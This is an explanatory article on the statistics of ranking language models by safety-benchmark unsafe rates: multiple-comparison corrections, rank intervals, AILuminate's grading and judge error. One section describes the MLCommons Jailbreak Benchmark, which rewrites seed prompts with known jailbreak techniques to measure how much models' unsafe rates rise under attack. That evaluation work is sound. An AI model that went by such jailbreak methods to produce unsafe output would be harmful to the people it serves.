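Sorting models by unsafe rate gives each one its own rank, even if they are all equally safe. If 20 models each had a true unsafe rate of 5%, failed independently of one another and answered 1,000 prompts once, chance would typically put the first at about 3.7% and the last at about 6.3%. A reader would conclude that the first model gives about 40% fewer unsafe responses than the last.

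### Twenty models and no significant pair

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in ten areas, including misinformation, self-harm and privacy. Software generated 25 prompts for each area, and Contreras dropped 24 of the 250 because the judge had scored them inconsistently. Average safety scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R.

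Contreras first ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether a set of averages differs by more than chance would explain, and found a significant overall difference between the models (p = .04). Contreras then compared every pair using Tukey's method, whose threshold is based on the gap that chance would produce between the highest and lowest of 20 equally good models. No pair differed significantly, not even the first and last models, which were 33.8 points apart.

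Contreras attributes this to the small sample of only ten scores per model, one for each area. The analysis also did not account for all the models answering prompts in the same areas, so the test counted the large differences between areas as noise. For example, the average score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Based on the published figures, two models had to differ by about 40 points to be significantly different.

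Contreras reports F statistics for models and for areas, which are enough to redo the calculation with the differences between areas removed. The F statistic for models rises from 1.7 to about 6.4, and Tukey's threshold falls to about 21 points. About 30 of the 190 pairs then differ significantly, each consisting of a model in the top ten and one in the bottom six. Claude Haiku 3.5 still doesn't differ significantly from the model in 14th place. Comparing the models on the 226 prompts instead of the ten area averages would probably separate more pairs, at least for prompts in these ten areas.

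### What 190 comparisons cost

Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all the models were equally safe, testing each pair with a 5% false positive rate would produce 9.5 false differences on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 190 pairs, each p-value has to be below 0.00026, which means an observed difference of 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the sample-size formula for two models, the squared term rises from 7.85 to 20.2, so the study needs about 2.6 times as many prompts:

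| Models | Pairs | False differences expected without correction, if all models are equally safe | Prompts needed, relative to one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 61 | 3.1 |

The earlier comparison of a model with a 5% unsafe rate and one with a 3% rate took 962 prompts. The same comparison takes about 2,470 prompts when it is one of 190. With only 962 prompts, the smallest gap that the study could detect with 80% power would rise from 2 points to 3.2.

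Comparing 19 models only with a reference model chosen in advance takes 19 comparisons and 1.9 times as many prompts as a single comparison. Testing only neighbours in the finished ranking doesn't reduce the number of comparisons to correct for in the same way, because which models are neighbours depends on the data.

The small gaps between neighbouring models are a bigger obstacle to a complete ranking than the correction is. If 20 models had true unsafe rates spaced half a percentage point apart, from 2% to 11.5%, a study would need about 50,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between a typical pair of neighbours. Even then, it would probably miss about four of the 19 gaps.

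### Holm, false discovery control and a joint model

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Without correction, at least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19.2% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction cut this to 4.2%.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and finds at least as many differences. It compares the smallest of the 190 p-values with 0.05/190. If that one passes, it compares the next smallest with 0.05/189, and continues until one fails. Bonferroni is still useful for planning a study and calculating intervals, because it applies one threshold to every pair.

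Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Chandrahas had only each model's overall score, and so could not pair the models' answers by question. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

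The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm. Holm limits the chance of reporting even one false difference, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false differences among those reported. To apply it, an evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. The evaluator then finds the last p-value below its limit and reports that difference and all those before it.

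Holm's test and Benjamini–Hochberg disagree on the MMLU scores. The three gaps that fail Holm's test have uncorrected p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03 by the ordinary formula for two proportions. Benjamini–Hochberg's limit for the largest of the 36 p-values is 0.05, and all 36 fall below it, so the method would report every difference. The many easy comparisons between distant models loosen the limit for the close ones, and any false differences will probably be between neighbouring models, which interest readers most. False discovery control is therefore better for choosing which of many models to test further than for publishing a ranking.

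*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, from August 2026, fits one mixed model to all the language models' scores, with an effect for each language model and random effects for questions and groups of questions. It applies this method to six models with about 7 billion parameters each, whose accuracy on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Paired tests without correction found five significant differences among the 15 pairs, and Bonferroni and Holm corrections each reduced that to three. The mixed model with a Bonferroni threshold found two, because the third pair's p-value of 0.0034 was just above the threshold of 0.0033.

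The mixed model doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, so an evaluator still has to apply Holm or a similar method to its results. Leaving out the random effect for questions, as the paper's first attempt did, has the same result as ignoring the areas in Contreras's study. The standard error of a difference was 1.57 points without the random effect and 1.30 with it, compared with 1.28 in the paired tests.

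The paper's mixed model uses a single error variance for every pair of models. This was harmless for six models with similar scores. On a safety benchmark, however, a pair with unsafe rates of 1% and 2% has about a twelfth of the variance of a pair with rates of 20% and 25%. A shared variance would hide a real difference between the two safer models and exaggerate the evidence for a difference between the two less safe ones. For most safety rankings, separate paired tests with Holm's correction are the better default, and a logistic mixed model is a reasonable alternative when the data are incomplete.

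### Intervals for differences and for ranks

Two models that answered the same prompts can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use is too strict. With 962 prompts, a model with a 5% unsafe rate has an interval from 3.6% to 6.4%, and a model with a 3% rate has one from 1.9% to 4.1%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the difference is significant if it's the only comparison. Correcting for 190 comparisons widens that interval to between −0.6 and 4.6 points, and the difference is no longer significant. If a report publishes the interval for each difference, readers don't have to infer significance from overlap.

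An evaluator can turn the corrected tests into an interval for each model's rank. The best rank in the interval is one plus the number of models that are significantly safer than it. The worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly less safe than it. If the tests keep the chance of any false difference below 5%, all the intervals contain the true ranks at least 95% of the time.

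The table shows six hypothetical models that each answered the same 2,000 prompts once. It uses Wang's rule of thumb for the variance of a paired difference and a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs:

| Model | Unsafe rate | Possible ranks | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 1–2 | a |
| B | 2.6% | 1–3 | a, b |
| C | 3.4% | 2–3 | b |
| D | 5.0% | 4–5 | c |
| E | 5.6% | 4–5 | c |
| F | 9.0% | 6 | d |

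Models that share a letter don't differ significantly, and the groups can overlap. For example, model A can be significantly safer than model C while model B doesn't differ significantly from either. Separate tiers would require placing B with either A or C, and the data don't support one choice over the other.

Sharing a group doesn't prove that two models are equally safe. To claim that, the evaluator has to show that the interval for their difference lies inside a margin chosen beforehand.

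An evaluator can also get rank intervals from a bootstrap over prompts by ranking the models on each resample. This method is simple but less reliable when models are nearly tied. The resamples tend to repeat the order in the original data, even if that order arose by chance, so the intervals can be too narrow.

### How AILuminate turns an unsafe rate into a grade

A grade puts models into groups with fixed boundaries. AILuminate assigns one overall grade and one for each of its 12 hazard categories, and takes most of the boundaries from a reference system:

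| Grade | Unsafe rate required |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Ghosh and colleagues take the two accessible systems (those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters) with the lowest unsafe rates, and use the higher of the two rates as the reference. If the reference rate is 4%, a model needs 2% or less for Very Good, and it gets Fair from 6% and Poor from 12%. They expect the reference to improve over time, so an unchanged model could get a lower grade in a later version of the benchmark.

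Ghosh and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty but calculate an error band for only one, the judge. The band's limits come from how often the judge passes unsafe responses and how often it flags safe ones. They warn that the band can span several grades and widens as a model's score gets worse. They also argue that the judge's errors affect grades much less than scores, because the judge makes the same mistakes on the reference system.

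But a shared error doesn't cancel in a ratio. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 5% of safe ones. If the reference has a true unsafe rate of 4%, the judge reports 8.8%. A model with a true rate of 1% scores 5.95%, so its ratio is 0.68 instead of 0.25 and it gets Good instead of Very Good. A model with a true rate of 16% scores 20.2%, so its ratio is 2.3 instead of 4 and it gets Fair instead of Poor. False flags push every ratio towards 1, which makes models look more alike than they are. No model could get Excellent with this judge, since it would flag 5% of responses even from a model that never fails.

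In its questions and answers about version 1.1, MLCommons says the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements. That is true for random errors, but not for consistent ones like these.

### A score close to a boundary

The chance that a model belongs on the other side of a boundary is easy to estimate for sampling error alone. If a model has a measured unsafe rate of 4% and the boundary is at 5%, the estimate is 1 point from the boundary. If the prompts are independent and all true rates seemed about equally likely before the test, the chances are:

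| Prompts | Standard error, points | Chance that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.24 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 12,000 | 0.18 | Practically zero |

AILuminate bases its overall grade on 12,000 prompts and each hazard grade on 1,000. Sampling error is therefore fairly unlikely to change the overall grade unless the score is very close to a boundary. Hazard grades are less certain. If many of the 1,000 prompts are variants of the same requests, they could give only as much information as 250 independent prompts, which would raise a 5% chance of a wrong grade to 21%.

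A boundary that depends on a reference system is also an estimate. If the 5% boundary is 1.5 times the reference's failure rate of 3.3%, and the reference also answered 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the distance between the model and the boundary is about 1.05 percentage points instead of 0.62. The chance that the model is on the wrong side of the boundary rises from 5% to about 17% if the two systems fail on unrelated prompts, and to somewhat less than 17% if they fail on the same ones.

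If each of a model's 12 hazard grades had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the model would have a 46% chance of at least one wrong grade. Excellent is particularly hard to confirm for a single hazard. A model qualifies with one unsafe response in 1,000, but the exact 95% interval for that result reaches 0.56%, more than five times the 0.1% limit.

An evaluator can show this uncertainty by publishing the probability of each grade, such as 83% Good and 17% Fair. Buyers who need a single grade can still use the most likely one and see when a small change in the data would alter it.

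### Grading a change from the baseline

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses the same five grades to measure how well models resist attacks. It first sends a model 264 unchanged seed prompts, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, to get a baseline. It then rewrites the prompts with known jailbreak techniques and sends them again. The resilience gap is the share of safe responses at baseline minus the share under attack.

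Across eight open-weight models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones had lower unsafe rates under attack than at baseline. The larger models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have missed harmful content in unusual formats. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

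Ranking models by the gap between their unsafe response rates with and without attacks can place a less safe model ahead of a safer one. A model that goes from 2% to 8% unsafe responses under attack has a gap of 6 points, and one that goes from 20% to 22% has a gap of 2, but the second model is less safe both with and without attacks. The benchmark avoids this problem by basing its grade on the unsafe rate under attack, divided by a fixed reference rate. The reference is the unsafe rate of the second-best smaller model on the unchanged prompts.

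That reference rate comes from at most 264 responses. If the reference model failed on 29 of them, its rate would be 11%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 15%. The boundary between Good and Fair, at 1.5 times the reference, could then be from 11% to 22%, so a model with an 18% unsafe rate under attack could get either grade.

The hazard results rest on even fewer failures. With 24 seeds and eight models, each category has 192 baseline responses. Three of these were unsafe for violent crimes (1.56%) and seven for indiscriminate weapons (3.65%). These two categories had the largest gaps, 15.11 points for violent crimes and 14.20 for indiscriminate weapons, but their order would have reversed if the judge had flagged two more baseline responses about violent crimes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes the 24-seed baseline as the smallest sample in its process and the easiest to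 enlarge.

Judge error is a bigger problem. The earlier false positive rate of 37.9% can't apply to these responses, because every model would then have a measured unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the rate under attack was only 18.65%. MLCommons measured that error on 859 responses that came from only 15 seed prompts and were probably harder to label than the benchmark's typical response, so the judge's actual error on the benchmark is unknown. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe responses at baseline and 8% under attack, a perfectly safe model would have a 6-point gap between the two conditions. An evaluator has to hand-label samples from both conditions to rule this out.

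### Whether 40 prompts can separate almost every pair of models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that a 40-prompt test distinguishes 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models on at least one of eight benchmarks. Of the 41 pairs it does not distinguish, 24 are versions or sizes of a model from the same company. This seems to contradict the finding that no two of 20 models differed significantly on 226 prompts.

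The claim uses a different standard, which counts two models as separated if their safety levels differ by more than a threshold on at least one benchmark. The threshold for each benchmark is the researchers' estimate of the smallest difference a 40-prompt test can resolve, based on how easily the models in their study could be confused with each other. The paper doesn't give the rate at which this standard would separate two identical models, so readers can't convert the 99.5% into a false positive rate.

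Comparing two models on eight benchmarks makes a false separation more likely than comparing them on one. If the threshold had a 5% false positive rate on each benchmark and the errors were independent, two identical models would be separated on at least one benchmark 34% of the time. At 10% per benchmark, it would be 57%. To keep the overall rate at or below 5%, a Bonferroni correction would require a false positive rate of 0.6% on each benchmark, so separating two models would take a larger score difference.

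Testing each pair on eight benchmarks also raises the share of true separations. If the benchmarks were independent, a test that separated only half of the pairs on each one would separate 99.6% on at least one. These benchmarks overlap, so the share on each was probably above half, but separate figures for each benchmark would be more informative about the test than the combined one. The test also takes 320 prompts rather than 40, because an evaluator who doesn't know which benchmark will separate a pair has to send 40 from each of the eight.

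The researchers' claim concerns detecting whether an API provider has replaced one model with another, and any difference between the models is useful for that. A ranking also has to show which model is better. A test can separate two models on both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard while each model leads on one of them, because the two benchmarks reward opposite tendencies. Most of the 8,911 pairs are also far apart and easy to order, whereas readers of a ranking usually want to compare models that are close together.

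Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected a second set of responses from 16 models on 500 prompts each. An evaluator could measure the false separation rate by giving the same model the 40-prompt tests twice and counting how often any of the eight benchmarks separates the two runs. The rate would probably depend on the benchmark, since repeated responses changed labels far more often on TruthfulQA than on Do-Not-Answer.

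### What a published ranking should report

- The models' exact versions, the temperature and other settings, the test dates and any system prompt.
- Whether the scores describe only the benchmark's prompts or all prompts of that kind.
- The number of prompts, the number of templates or seed requests behind them, and the number of samples per prompt.
- The rule for labelling a response unsafe, and the judge's error rates for each model, with the number of hand labels behind them.
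- Each model's unsafe rate with its 95% interval, and the number of missing or invalid responses.
- The difference between each pair of models, with an interval corrected for all the pairs compared, including pairs that the publication leaves out.
- The correction method and the number of comparisons it covers.
- A range of possible ranks for each model, and groups of models that the data can't separate.
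- For grades, the boundaries, the reference system's rate with its interval, the benchmark version and the probability of each grade.
- Separate rankings for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, or the weights used to combine them.
- The label for every response, with an anonymous code for each prompt if the prompts are confidential, so that others can run paired comparisons.
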